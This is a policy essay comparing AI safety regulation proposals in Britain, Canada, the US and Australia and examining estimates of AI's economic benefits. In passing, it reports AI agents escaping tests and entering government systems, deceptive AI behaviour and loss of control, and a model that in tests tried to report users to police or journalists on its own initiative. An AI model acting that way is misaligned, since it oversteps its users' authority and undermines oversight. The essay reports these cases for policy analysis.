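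Liability suits ordinary harms better than catastrophes, since compensation can help a worker sacked because of faulty software but not the victims of a pandemic. The threat of being sued might still make developers more careful, but a company can't lose more than it has, so the threat gets no stronger as the possible harm grows from very bad to catastrophic. For ordinary harms, the problem is often that the wrong company pays. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers are far too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot a risk or prevent the harm. A garage owner who knew this would have good reason to be wary of using AI.

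Incident reporting is useful for both ordinary harms and catastrophes. A regulator can look through many reports of ordinary harms to find a common fault. Catastrophes are too rare for that, so near misses may be the only warning. Before the October hearing, the committee planned to ask the companies whether they would accept compulsory reporting of deceptive behaviour by AI systems and of evidence that people had lost control of them, according to LBC.

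Staff are often the first to know about such incidents. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the former employees said that commercial pressures, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives can discourage people from speaking up.

The companies' best evidence against new rules was OpenAI's decision not to release a model. Tom Duff Gordon, who runs OpenAI's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told the committee that the company had scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't refuse enough" and its alignment had not progressed enough. He offered this as proof that OpenAI was not racing to the bottom, according to LBC. The decision is fair evidence that a developer will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but OpenAI chose the standard, ran the test and made the decision itself. The committee had heard that companies use different thresholds, so another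 developer with the same results might have released its model, and no British authority could have stopped it.

### Who would decide, and under what law

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a model's deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment.

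Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the ministers' decision. For instance, ministers might decide that no company may release a model that lets an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. AISI would work out how to test for this, and the regulator would block any model that failed the test.

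This has clear advantages. How much danger to accept is a political question, but developers now largely decide it themselves. AISI's scientists could also keep working closely with companies without having to punish them, which should partly address Clifford's worry about losing developers' trust.

The ministers' part, setting the threshold, looks the hardest. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A threshold has to rest on some view of how likely a disaster is, and AISI may not be able to tell ministers that, even though it can tell them how a model did on a test. Ministers also want growth and may be tempted to set the threshold where no important company will fail. To guard against this, the committee would entitle companies, the public and Parliament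 to know who set each limit, on what evidence, and what right they had to challenge it.

A regulator would be only part of the system. The committee thinks five approaches may be necessary, since each has limitations by itself:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies
- criminal penalties for people who misuse models to cause harm
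- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

Targeted rules and a general duty to prevent harm complement each other well. A targeted rule is clear but covers only dangers that somebody has already foreseen. A general duty also covers unforeseen dangers, though it leaves developers less sure what they have to do. Digital rights help people whom a system has already wronged, so they mostly concern ordinary harm. Criminal law can apply to a person who misuses a model, but it does not address loss of control, where there may be no criminal.

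Five approaches and another regulator could easily make the law more confusing, and at least 13 regulators already have some responsibility for AI. The Public Accounts Committee received evidence that unclear rules and opaque enforcement thresholds already cause British businesses cost and delay. The business committee asks the government to explain how existing, proposed and new laws will fit together. This matters a great deal by the committee's own reasoning, because a small firm that can't work out which rules apply to an AI product is unlikely to feel reassured by them.

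The government should, by convention, reply by mid-January 2027. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, sounds sympathetic. On 30 November he told MPs that AI could change many things for the better "if the guardrails are there". He read from a letter in which AISI warned, with considerable uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

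### Canada's version

Five months earlier, Canada's ministers started from the same idea but reached a much milder conclusion in AI for All. They call trust "the north star of this strategy", deny that it slows innovation, and argue that a country that protects its people can move faster.

Supporters of this view cite evidence that Canadians are unusually suspicious of AI. A study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems. Canadians are about evenly split on whether AI is good for society (34%) or harmful (36%), and half see it as a threat to humanity. The strategy names low trust as one of two "binding constraints" on deeper use of AI.

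The other constraint is low AI literacy. Canada ranked 44th of 47 on AI training and literacy, and only 24% of Canadians report having had any training. People may distrust AI partly because they have never used it. If so, a free course might raise trust as much as a new law would, without making any AI system safer. The government plans a good deal of AI education, including literacy material for a million students.

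The safeguards mainly address everyday harms. Ministers promise a stronger privacy law with special protection for children's data, online safety laws, legal tools against deepfakes, and work on watermarks that identify AI-generated content. A Canada Trusted AI Certification programme would help people find trustworthy products, which is close to what the garage owner needs. It would do much less to prevent catastrophe, since someone who wants to build a biological weapon has no reason to choose a certified product.

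For the most serious risks, the government relies on research and cooperation. It would give the Canadian AI Safety Institute C$50 million to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models openly, and it would work with frontier developers to protect Canadians and critical systems from cyber and national security threats. The strategy's safety chapter includes no power to demand access to a model or stop its release. The institute's C$50 million is less than 2.5% of the more than C$2 billion of spending that Global Government Forum counted in the strategy. The government set aside the same amount for a programme to help artists and other creators use AI on their own terms. A testing institute can do useful work on a small budget, so the comparison doesn't prove neglect, but it suggests that catastrophic risk was not the government's main worry.

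The Canadian Press complained that the strategy is light on timelines and details, and this applies especially to safety. Ministers set dates for the new jobs (2031) and for the share of businesses using AI (2034), but not for the privacy law, the online safety laws or the certification programme. They also don't explain what a product must do to earn a certificate, or who would check it. If trust comes before adoption, one would expect the safeguards to have the firmest deadlines.

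Timing explains some of the difference from Britain, since the strategy came out in June, before the whistleblowers' evidence that alarmed British MPs. The authors also had different jobs, since a committee can ask for a Bill without having to draft it, pay for it or defend it to American companies.

### Everyday trust and rare catastrophes

Canada's choices raise a difficulty for the British committee. Its view of trust, even if correct, does not clearly explain why a regulator needs the power to pause training. The garage owner wants accurate invoices. Liability rules, data protection and a decent certificate would address most of the owner's worries, which have no obvious connection to whether a developer can contain an unreleased model.

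The committee's best answer is that the same models can produce both the useful products and the severe dangers. It stresses that frontier AI, unlike a conventional tool, serves many purposes. A model that handles invoices may also be able to find weaknesses in the software that runs a power grid. If it did serious damage, the authorities might have to suspend it, and the garage would lose its service too. Customers might also turn against AI products that had nothing to do with the accident. The incidents that the committee blames for damaging trust fit this account fairly well, since they involved agents escaping tests and entering government systems rather than a chatbot giving a customer bad advice.

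The argument from trust is a good one for preventing disasters that people can already imagine. It is weaker for dangers that few people have heard of, because trust depends on what people believe about a risk rather than its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an engineered pandemic would not stop anyone from using a chatbot if nobody knew about it. If the public were complacent, the argument would give ministers little reason to act, even though the danger would be the same.

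Some of the committee's own proposals might reduce trust for a while. Under compulsory incident reporting, for example, the public would learn about near misses that companies now keep to themselves. The committee could answer that trust based on ignorance won't last, and that a country that has relied on such trust to build AI into its hospitals and banks has the most to lose when something goes wrong. That seems right, but how much it should influence policy depends on how likely an accident is, which surveys of public trust don't measure.

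Catastrophic misuse would also hurt people who had never adopted AI. In November 2026 attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. LBC reported that Burnham told MPs the attackers had used AI tools. Payments continued and there was no evidence that the attackers took personal data, but a worse attack could have left pensioners without money, whether or not they used AI.

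The committee therefore needs a second argument for the strongest powers it proposes, which is that a government accountable to Parliament should decide what risks society accepts. Byrne's remark about dangers that companies cannot control is similar, and neither point concerns productivity. For a power to halt training, this second argument probably matters more than the one about growth. It also applies when a safeguard makes the country poorer, where ministers can't use the argument from trust to decide how much growth to give up.

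## The view that preventing catastrophe should come first

Other advisers think a government should prevent a catastrophe even if doing so sacrifices a good deal of economic growth. They argue that holding back a new model that turns out to be safe deprives people of its benefits only for the length of the delay, perhaps a year, whereas no later decision can undo the harm from allowing a model that helps someone start a pandemic.

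Clifford also called his plan an asymmetric bet, but he was comparing investment with inaction. For people who put preventing catastrophe first, the choice is between a delay and a disaster, so the asymmetry favours caution.

Delay still harms some people, such as a patient who dies the year before a new drug arrives. But a government that waits can change its mind, whereas some steps become irreversible long before anyone comes to harm. For example, a company can't take back a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, once it has published them or a thief has stolen them.

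The argument needs two further premises. The catastrophe has to be reasonably likely, because almost any technology could conceivably end in disaster. The delay also has to be temporary. If a hostile state gained a permanent lead in the meantime, the cautious country would also suffer an irreversible loss.

### Why developers may not stop by themselves

Developers suffer only part of the damage from their accidents and weak security. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants hidden flaws in an AI system to exploit in a future war. The flaws don't hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, so it has little reason to pay for protection. A developer that spends heavily on security also falls behind if its competitors don't do the same.

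Being honest can even put an AI developer at a competitive disadvantage, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the think tank CNAS. Anthropic drew criticism after disclosing that its Claude Opus 4 model, in certain tests, tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists, although later tests found similar behaviour in several other leading models. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the results might expose the company to liability or regulation.

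Companies sometimes hold a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But a cautious company bears all the losses from its caution, while everyone shares the benefit.

### The Gladstone AI action plan

Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed American officials on AI, turned this reasoning into a detailed plan. Officials had told Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run it, that the risks were significant but another department's job. In late 2021 the brothers found a State Department bureau that worked on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. A year later the bureau invited bids for a study to help it decide whether to monitor AI as well, and Gladstone won the $250,000 contract, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*.

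The company published the plan in March 2024. Its executive summary, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), describes thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people. These included American, British and Canadian government officials, cloud providers, safety organisations, security experts, and formal and informal contacts at the leading AI companies. The plan includes a disclaimer that it does not reflect the views of the US government, and the State Department did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

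The Gladstone report published only thin evidence from its two hundred conversations. In *On the Gladstone Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mostly agreed with the report about the dangers but thought it gave an informed sceptic no reason to change their mind. The report quoted a few worried employees without saying how many of the others agreed. It also reported estimates of 4% to 20% for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe during 2024. None happened, but that was the most likely outcome even at 20%, so it is weak evidence about who was right. The data scientist David Bader saw "a lot of hype" in the plan along with many real threats, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024).

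Harris and colleagues thought advanced AI could destabilise the world much as nuclear weapons had. They feared that states would race to build it, and that the race would make fatal accidents and wars more likely. They therefore proposed an international agency, modelled on those used in arms control, to check that countries kept to agreed limits. Governments could track high-end chips, which are scarce, roughly as they track uranium under nuclear controls.

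Comparing chips to uranium is useful but imperfect, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from fewer chips and nothing similar happens with uranium. The authors acknowledged, TIME reported, that this could eventually make controlling AI through hardware impractical.

### Limits on compute and a licensing agency

The central proposal was a limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) explains that regulators like this measure because more compute generally improves performance, sometimes in surprising leaps, so they can use a threshold to identify the models most likely to be dangerous.

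Harris and colleagues wanted officials to work backwards from the warning time they would need in an emergency, defined as how long it should take someone starting from scratch to match today's best model. In their example, matching GPT-4 would take at least 18 months, even on the worst assumptions. A regulator would choose its own target and set the limits to achieve it.

In the example, as Mowshowitz describes it, obligations began at 10²³ operations, became stricter at 10²⁴, and became a ban at 10²⁵. An outside estimate puts GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵, so the example would have banned training a model that people had already been using for a year. One of the Gladstone authors replied that the numbers were all illustrative and that any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. That is reasonable, but readers were likely to treat the figures as a proposal.

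The executive branch would first introduce safeguards lasting one to three years. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration, which could write rules and license both the training and the release of advanced models. In an emergency, according to Mowshowitz, it could suspend licences or halt all such work, and companies could later sue for losses if the order proved unjustified. The proposal also called for the government to urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for offenders.

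Harris and colleagues put no figure on AI's economic benefits in their summary. They treated the benefits mainly as something to postpone, since the agency could raise the limit once developers had shown their models were safe. But if nobody could agree on what counted as proof, a temporary limit could last indefinitely. They acknowledged that excessive regulation might harm innovation. They also cited a safety researcher's warning that the risk will be greatest just when the technology seems about to deliver its greatest benefits, which is when a government would find it hardest to say no.

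### What became of the proposals

Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to outlaw large training runs without "some kind of exogenous shock". Congress never created the agency, though Gladstone AI tried again in June 2024 with a guide for legislators that covered licensing, liability and whistleblower protection. The Biden administration had only required developers above a compute threshold to submit reports, and the Trump administration ended that requirement in January 2025.

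The White House imposed something like a licence anyway in June 2026. Worried about cyber-attacks, it told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and officials approved early access one customer at a time. They had already blocked Anthropic's Fable that month for similar reasons. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, called this a de facto licensing regime and was glad that the government had acted at all, but complained that it had no defined standards for what makes a model safe to release. The White House had used a power similar to the one Gladstone proposed, but without the public agency or written rules that Gladstone had included.

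The administration then turned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on internal controls, checks by an internal team, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord leaves open the possibility of putting these steps into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It therefore leaves the incentives that worried Harris and colleagues largely unchanged.

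### Preparing without a ban

In the CNAS report, Egan and colleagues take catastrophic risk seriously but do not support a limit on training. They reject the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, a threshold close to Gladstone's example. They say a halt would have meant forgoing transformative breakthroughs. A pause would only have delayed the breakthroughs, unless it had become permanent or another country had made them first. Much of the disagreement between the two reports is over the effect of a delay. Harris and colleagues expect the benefits to still be available later, while Egan and colleagues worry that America would lose its place.

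They want the government to be able to notice a danger early, change policy quickly, and contain an accident. Ordinary federal rules can take two or three years to write. In the 180 days between Trump's January 2025 order on AI and the action plan that followed it, the length of the software tasks that AI could complete nearly tripled. Officials should therefore work out in advance which legal powers they would use in each kind of emergency.

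The main institution would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body. Egan and colleagues would raise its budget to $59.2 million a year, from between $10 million and $20 million. That is still only about 0.05% of the $109.1 billion that American investors put into AI in 2024. Testing would be voluntary at first, but officials would prepare a plan to make it compulsory if companies stopped cooperating.

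This is much cheaper than Gladstone's plan if the danger turns out to be small. But it relies on a warning arriving before the disaster, and on officials recognising it and having the legal authority to act. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that the Biden administration had used to demand information from developers, had partly lapsed by the time the report came out.

Egan and colleagues argue that a disaster would destroy the economic gain from AI. They point to nuclear power, where the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. They calculate that powering the whole world with nuclear energy in 2024 would have caused about 5,300 deaths from accidents and pollution, while generating the same amount of power from coal would have caused 4.4 million.

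The history supports their fear of a backlash, but it is less clear that better safeguards would prevent one. At Three Mile Island the containment worked as designed and nobody died, but the public still turned against nuclear power. The example also shows that excessive caution can kill people, so someone who puts growth first could fairly cite it against them. Their other example, aviation, is more encouraging. Early airlines asked for federal regulation because they thought it would make passengers trust them, and flying expanded enormously under strict safety rules.

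### Keeping the benefits of narrower AI

ControlAI, a British campaign group, offers a different way to keep the gain. Its 2025 brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes turning AISI into a statutory regulator and forbidding the most dangerous kinds of AI. But the Commons business committee later wanted to keep the regulator separate from AISI.

The regulator would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and would have to explain how they would shut it down if the risks became unacceptable. Large data centres would need another, and would have to track their hardware and know their customers. The third would cover applications built on a licensed model, and would be granted automatically if the application added no significant capability. A board could order the shutdown of any model or application.

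The prohibitions would apply even to smaller models. They would ban AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, escapes its designated environment, or improves other AI systems. They would also ban developing any system without a robust case that it is safe. The ban on AI that improves AI would be severe in 2026, when developers already use AI for much of their programming and research.

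ControlAI believes that Britain can give all this up and still prosper. In its campaign statement, reported in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, it credits specialised AI with growth, innovation and better public services. A Labour supporter likewise writes in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* that the UK deserves "the right kind of growth".

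AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts the structure of proteins, gives this argument some support, because it was a major scientific advance and could not run a company or plan an attack. But many of the expected gains come from general models, which serve many purposes, as the Commons committee stressed. If the most valuable abilities are also the most dangerous, a ban on general superintelligence would give up much more than ControlAI suggests. The country would lose those extra gains for as long as the ban lasted, which under the LabourList article's proposal would be the foreseeable future.

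*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 125 parliamentarians, 93 of them at Westminster, had backed ControlAI's campaign by 5 May 2026. They signed a short statement in favour of binding rules for the most powerful systems, so their support doesn't extend to every licence and prohibition in the brief. ControlAI has also presented a full draft bill to the Prime Minister's office. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reported that in December 2025 the government still insisted existing rules were sufficient.

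### Speculative threats

Critics say that these proposals impose definite burdens to prevent disasters that may never happen. Gladstone's example now seems to illustrate this. Developers have trained many models well beyond GPT-4 without causing mass deaths, so a ban at that level would have delayed useful technology for no visible benefit. This counts against setting a limit so low on the evidence available in 2024, though it doesn't show that the danger was imaginary, since people can take a serious risk without harm.

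The best reply is that biological defences take years to build, so a government that waits for proof will probably start too late. Experts have also underestimated the pace of AI. In one survey, most virologists expected no AI model to outperform a top virology team on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030, but Egan and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 had matched such teams by 2025. That result is a reason not to rely on having plenty of time, although a high test score is still a long way from a pandemic.

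A government can also choose measures that it would not regret if the danger proved small. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues accept intervention only against development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and they want any intervention to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. If AI research became dangerously automated, they would encourage companies to shift resources from the riskiest work to safety or to wider use of their existing AI, but they are unsure whether slowing progress would do more good than harm.

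### Rivals who do not stop

A country that stops training alone prevents only its own accidents, and it may let a less careful state take the lead. Harris and colleagues therefore wanted tighter controls on chip exports and, eventually, an international agreement. In Mowshowitz's account, they also argued that strict security helps America compete, because a lead is worth little if rivals can steal the models. This is a strong argument for guarding model weights, but a much weaker one for a ban on training, which would stop the leader while its competitors caught up.

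An agreement would solve the problem if China accepted it and others could check compliance. The Harris brothers now doubt that a treaty is achievable. In October 2026 they told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the US Senate would not ratify one. They expect the two presidents to negotiate directly only after an AI incident has killed people, and they say the technology to verify a Chinese halt doesn't yet exist. This is uncomfortable for people who want to prevent the first catastrophe, but it makes research on verification urgent. Fist and colleagues also recommend such research, and they would extend the American lead to gain time to manage the risks.

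### Power in a few licensed companies

Licensing could also leave a dangerous technology in very few hands. A limit just above today's best models protects the companies that have already built them, and a ban on open weights removes some of their cheapest competitors. Mowshowitz, who generally supported the Gladstone plan, criticised it for not addressing the worry that large companies would bend the rules to their advantage. The commentary *Incumbent Advantage* makes the same complaint about the September accord. The accord's signatories already had the required safety teams and auditors, so a law based on it would cost them little and could burden smaller rivals heavily.

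A high threshold would spare fewer small companies as computing gets cheaper. More than a hundred models will probably exceed ControlAI's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, so its proposed regulator would have to keep raising the figure or license a growing number of ordinary developers. Compulsory tests for dangerous abilities, like those Egan and colleagues want officials to have ready, would carry less of this risk, since any company whose model passed could release it.

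The government would gain power as well. Hashim's newsletter reported that Trump had regarded Anthropic as a national security threat, then met its chief executive at the G7 summit and found him "nice" and "smart". Anthropic was negotiating at the time over the restrictions on Fable. When officials can decide which models to allow without published standards, a company's market access may depend on how well its chief executive gets on with the President.

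## How large and how certain the economic gain is

The economic loss from delaying or restricting AI depends on how much growth it would otherwise bring. National reports usually give one large estimate, such as £400 billion for Britain or A$116 billion for Australia. Most of these estimates come from a few simple multiplications, and different reasonable inputs can change the result tenfold.

### How economists build a national figure

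Economists usually calculate the gain by multiplying estimates of the share of work tasks AI can speed up, the share of firms that will use it, and how much it saves on each task. Suppose AI can help with 40% of the work in an economy, half of all firms use it, and it makes the affected work 30% more productive. The economy then produces 6% more output with the same workers and equipment (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3). Economists call this a gain in total factor productivity, or multifactor productivity.

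Labour productivity, or output per worker, should rise by more than 6%, because firms that become more productive tend to buy more equipment. A common shortcut for estimating the rise is to divide the 6% by the share of national income that goes to labour. If that share is 60%, labour productivity rises by 10%, or about one percentage point a year for a decade. To estimate the GDP gain from this, economists assume that AI doesn't change the total hours people work. If AI put many people out of work, GDP would rise by less than output per worker.

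Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) apply this method to the G7 countries in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. They work at the OECD, but the study does not represent its official view. To estimate the saving per task, they used experiments with workers, which found gains of about 14% in customer service and up to 56% in coding. They averaged the three most precise results and got 30%.

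The share of tasks AI can help with is based on existing ratings of whether a language model could make each task much faster. That share is 50% to 80% in finance, computing and professional services, but only about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. The estimated gain therefore depends heavily on a country's mix of industries. The five most exposed sectors make up about a quarter of the American economy and 23% of the British one, but only around 15% in Japan, Italy and Germany.

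Adoption is probably the hardest part to forecast. Filippucci and colleagues count only firms that use AI in their core business, which excludes those that only use a chatbot for the occasional email. In their slow scenario, they assume that AI will spread as electricity did, in the medium one as computers and the internet did, and in the fast one as mobile phones did. Adoption then reaches between 30% and about 60% by 2034 in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany. Britain had no comparable statistics on current use, so they estimated it from the country's skills, industries and digital infrastructure.

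One estimate is that AI would add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in Britain and the United States over ten years, and between 0.2 and 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. By comparison, computers and the internet added about 1 to 1.5 points a year in the United States during the 1990s boom.

Each range spans different scenarios, and nobody has assigned probabilities to them. The low and high ends differ in the technology they assume as well as the speed of adoption. The low end assumes language models as they were in 2023, while the high end adds software built on top of those models. Even the 1.3-point estimate therefore leaves out the large improvement in the models themselves since 2023. On the other hand, researchers tend to run experiments on tasks where AI works well, so an ordinary firm may save much less than 30%.

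### Acemoglu's low estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu used much the same method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and estimated a gain of about 0.1 percentage points a year. The Productivity Commission, Australia's official economic adviser, breaks down his calculation in an appendix to *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025).

Acemoglu assumed that AI could help with 20% of tasks, but that using it would be profitable for only 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of economic activity. He estimated that AI would save 27% of labour on easy tasks and 7% on hard ones, or 21.5% on average. Labour receives a little over half of the income in the affected industries, so a saving in labour alone raises their total productivity by 11.5%. Multiplying 4.6% by 11.5% gives an economy-wide productivity gain of 0.53% over the whole decade.

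The Commission objects mainly to the 23% figure. It comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, and applies to firms that each build their own system at 2022 prices. The same study found that 88% of the tasks would be profitable to automate if one system could serve the whole United States. That is closer to how firms buy language models, which a few large developers build and everyone else rents. The Commission notes that a chatbot subscription costs around A$40 a month, while a 1% rise in the average Australian worker's productivity is worth A$150 a month.

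It therefore raised the profitable share to 70%, halfway between 50% for custom-built systems and 90% for ready-made ones. It also assumed that half of all uses save equipment and office space as well as labour, because a programmer who finishes sooner frees up a desk and a laptop. With both changes, multifactor productivity rises 2.3% over ten years, more than four times Acemoglu's estimate.

The criticism of the 23% is convincing, and other evidence suggests that Acemoglu was too pessimistic. The Commission cites a 2024 American survey in which AI was already saving 1.4% of working hours. If workers had turned all of that time into extra output, the gain by Acemoglu's method would have been about 0.75%, more than he expected in a decade, though some presumably worked less instead. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025), a review of recent projections,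 puts the American gain in total factor productivity at 0.3 to 0.7 points a year, compared with roughly 0.05 in Acemoglu's estimate. The OECD has raised its forecasts. Its 2024 study, *Miracle or Myth?*, had main estimates of 0.4 to 0.9 points a year for labour productivity, and the top of the range is now 1.3.

The studies by Acemoglu, the Commission, and Filippucci and colleagues are not fully independent. All three rely on the same ratings of which tasks a language model can speed up, so an error in those ratings would affect them all. The higher estimates are also imprecise. In the Commission's comparison, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel have a central estimate of 6.8% over ten years, with a range from 0.7% to 12.4%.

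Acemoglu could also be nearly right about measured growth. Workers whom AI replaces may move to less productive jobs, and firms may take years to reorganise. Official statistics also tend to miss free products and better quality. According to one estimate the Commission cites, counting free digital content properly would have added 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth between 2005 and 2015, which is as large as the whole effect Acemoglu estimates for AI. His estimate is now a poor central forecast, but a government would be unwise to rule it out.

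### Britain's £400 billion

In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee quotes the full OECD range for Britain and then converts it into "up to" £38 billion of extra output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The committee notes in a footnote that the sums use current GDP, about £2.9 trillion.

It's easy to reproduce the sums. An extra 1.3% of £2.9 trillion is £38 billion. Growth of 1.3% for ten years compounds to 13.8%, and 13.8% of £2.9 trillion is £400 billion. The low end of the range needs the same treatment, but the committee gives no figure in pounds for it:

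| Extra growth a year | Extra output in the first year | Extra yearly output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | about £12 billion | about £120 billion |
| 1.3 points | about £38 billion | about £400 billion |

So the same study supports a gain of £120 billion as well as one of £400 billion. "Up to" is accurate, but a reader who remembers only the £400 billion will forget that it comes from the fast scenario, in which British firms adopt AI as quickly as people adopted mobile phones.

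The phrase "each year" could also mislead. AI adds £38 billion in the first year and a similar amount on top in each later year, so in the second year the economy is about £76 billion larger than it would have been without AI. The calculation leaves out ordinary growth. If the economy would have grown by 1.2% a year anyway, the gain after ten years would be nearer £445 billion, because AI would be improving a larger economy.

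The £400 billion figure in Matt Clifford's plan was for 2030 and came from a different study, so the match seems coincidental. Even at the OECD's top rate, five years of growth would add only about £190 billion.

### The Australian figures

Australian reports often quote estimates of A$116 billion, A$115 billion and A$160–235 billion for the economic gain from AI. The first two have separate origins, although they look like the same estimate rounded differently.

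The A$116 billion estimate comes from the Productivity Commission. It divided its 2.3% gain by labour's 53% share of income to get a rise in labour productivity of about 4.3%. If employment and working hours stayed the same, that rise would add A$116 billion, or A$4,400 a person, to Australia's 2023–24 GDP of A$2.67 trillion.

The Commission describes the A$116 billion as extra GDP "over the next decade", but it is best read as how much larger annual GDP would be by the end of the decade. The figure is 4.3% of one year's GDP, which makes it a yearly amount. In the same appendix, the Commission applies a 0.5% productivity gain from better use of data to the same GDP and calls the result A$13 billion annually. If the gain grew evenly to A$116 billion a year, the total over ten years would be about A$640 billion. Dividing A$116 billion by ten to get a yearly benefit therefore severely understates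 the Commission's forecast.

The A$115 billion comes from *Australia’s Generative AI opportunity* (2023), by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry group. It is the yearly value by 2030 in their fast scenario, compared with A$75 billion in the medium scenario and A$45 billion in the slow one. The report covers only generative AI, which it estimates could automate 22% of the hours people spend on tasks and help with another 22%. About 70% of the value comes from labour productivity, 20% from better quality and 10% from new products. The Tech Council confirmed to a New South Wales parliamentary committee that nobody had peer reviewed the research.

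The two slower scenarios have mostly dropped out of the debate. OpenAI used the fastest scenario's figure, A$115 billion a year by 2030, in its proposals for Australia. The University of Sydney's *Big tech says AI could boost economy* (2025) urged caution because the company has a commercial interest in Australian regulation. But people who want more safeguards also use the figure. Kate Chaney's *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025) cites it as what AI adoption could add, without mentioning that it comes from the fastest of three scenarios. Chaney advocates testing AI before and after release and has no obvious reason to exaggerate its benefits, so commercial interest probably isn't the only reason people quote the highest figure.

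The highest range, A$160–235 billion, is from *Unleashing growth* (2025) by the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences & Engineering (ATSE). ATSE starts from a possible economy-wide productivity gain of 16%. It assumes that 31–43% of this is adopted by 2034 and makes a deduction for the time workers need to adjust. That gives A$115–165 billion from existing industries. New products, data centres and similar sources bring the total to A$135–190 billion a year by 2034 under current government policy. The highest range also assumes that the government spends A$5 billion on training, computing and other support.

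ATSE therefore attributes only A$25–45 billion a year to its proposed policy. That would still be an excellent return on A$5 billion, but it is smaller than the uncertainty about what would happen without the policy, which is A$55 billion. The Australian Academy of Science nevertheless says in its *Submission* to a parliamentary inquiry into AI that A$160–235 billion could be added if the initiatives go ahead. A reader would conclude that the initiatives produce all of it.

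EY's *The economic upside of Artificial Intelligence for Australia* also estimates a gain of A$116 billion, but as the top of a range that starts at A$95 billion. EY's multifactor productivity gain of 2.0% to 2.4% is close to the Commission's, but EY equates its dollar range to 2.6% to 3.2% of GDP, where the Commission has 4.3%. EY's percentages imply an economy of about A$3.6 trillion, presumably a forecast for the mid-2030s. Its top figure happens to match the Commission's because it is a smaller percentage of a larger economy.

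| Source | Headline figure | What it measures | Lowest figure in the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity Commission | A$116 billion | Yearly GDP after about ten years, at 2023–24 prices | A$26 billion, using the lowest published estimate |
| Microsoft and Tech Council of Australia | A$115 billion | Yearly value by 2030, generative AI only | A$45 billion |
| ATSE | A$160–235 billion | Yearly GDP in 2034, with new public investment | A$85 billion |

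### How a gain became the cost of regulation

In an interim report announced in August 2025, Australia's Productivity Commission found that AI would likely add more than A$116 billion to economic activity. Commissioner Stephen King separately warned that economy-wide rules specific to AI could leave the country behind and limit the opportunity, but he did not say by how much.

Journalists soon linked the two statements. The headline of Brookes's *PC wants stay on AI rules to unlock $116bn* suggests that holding off on new rules would release the money. Cyber Daily's *Chalmers & Productivity Commission bullish on AI, but others not so sure* says that regulations could get in the way of the gain, and *AI Could Boost the Economy by Billions If Not Hindered by Laws* says the A$116 billion depends on the government not stifling AI with tough laws. These are loose but defensible summaries of the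 Commission's view.

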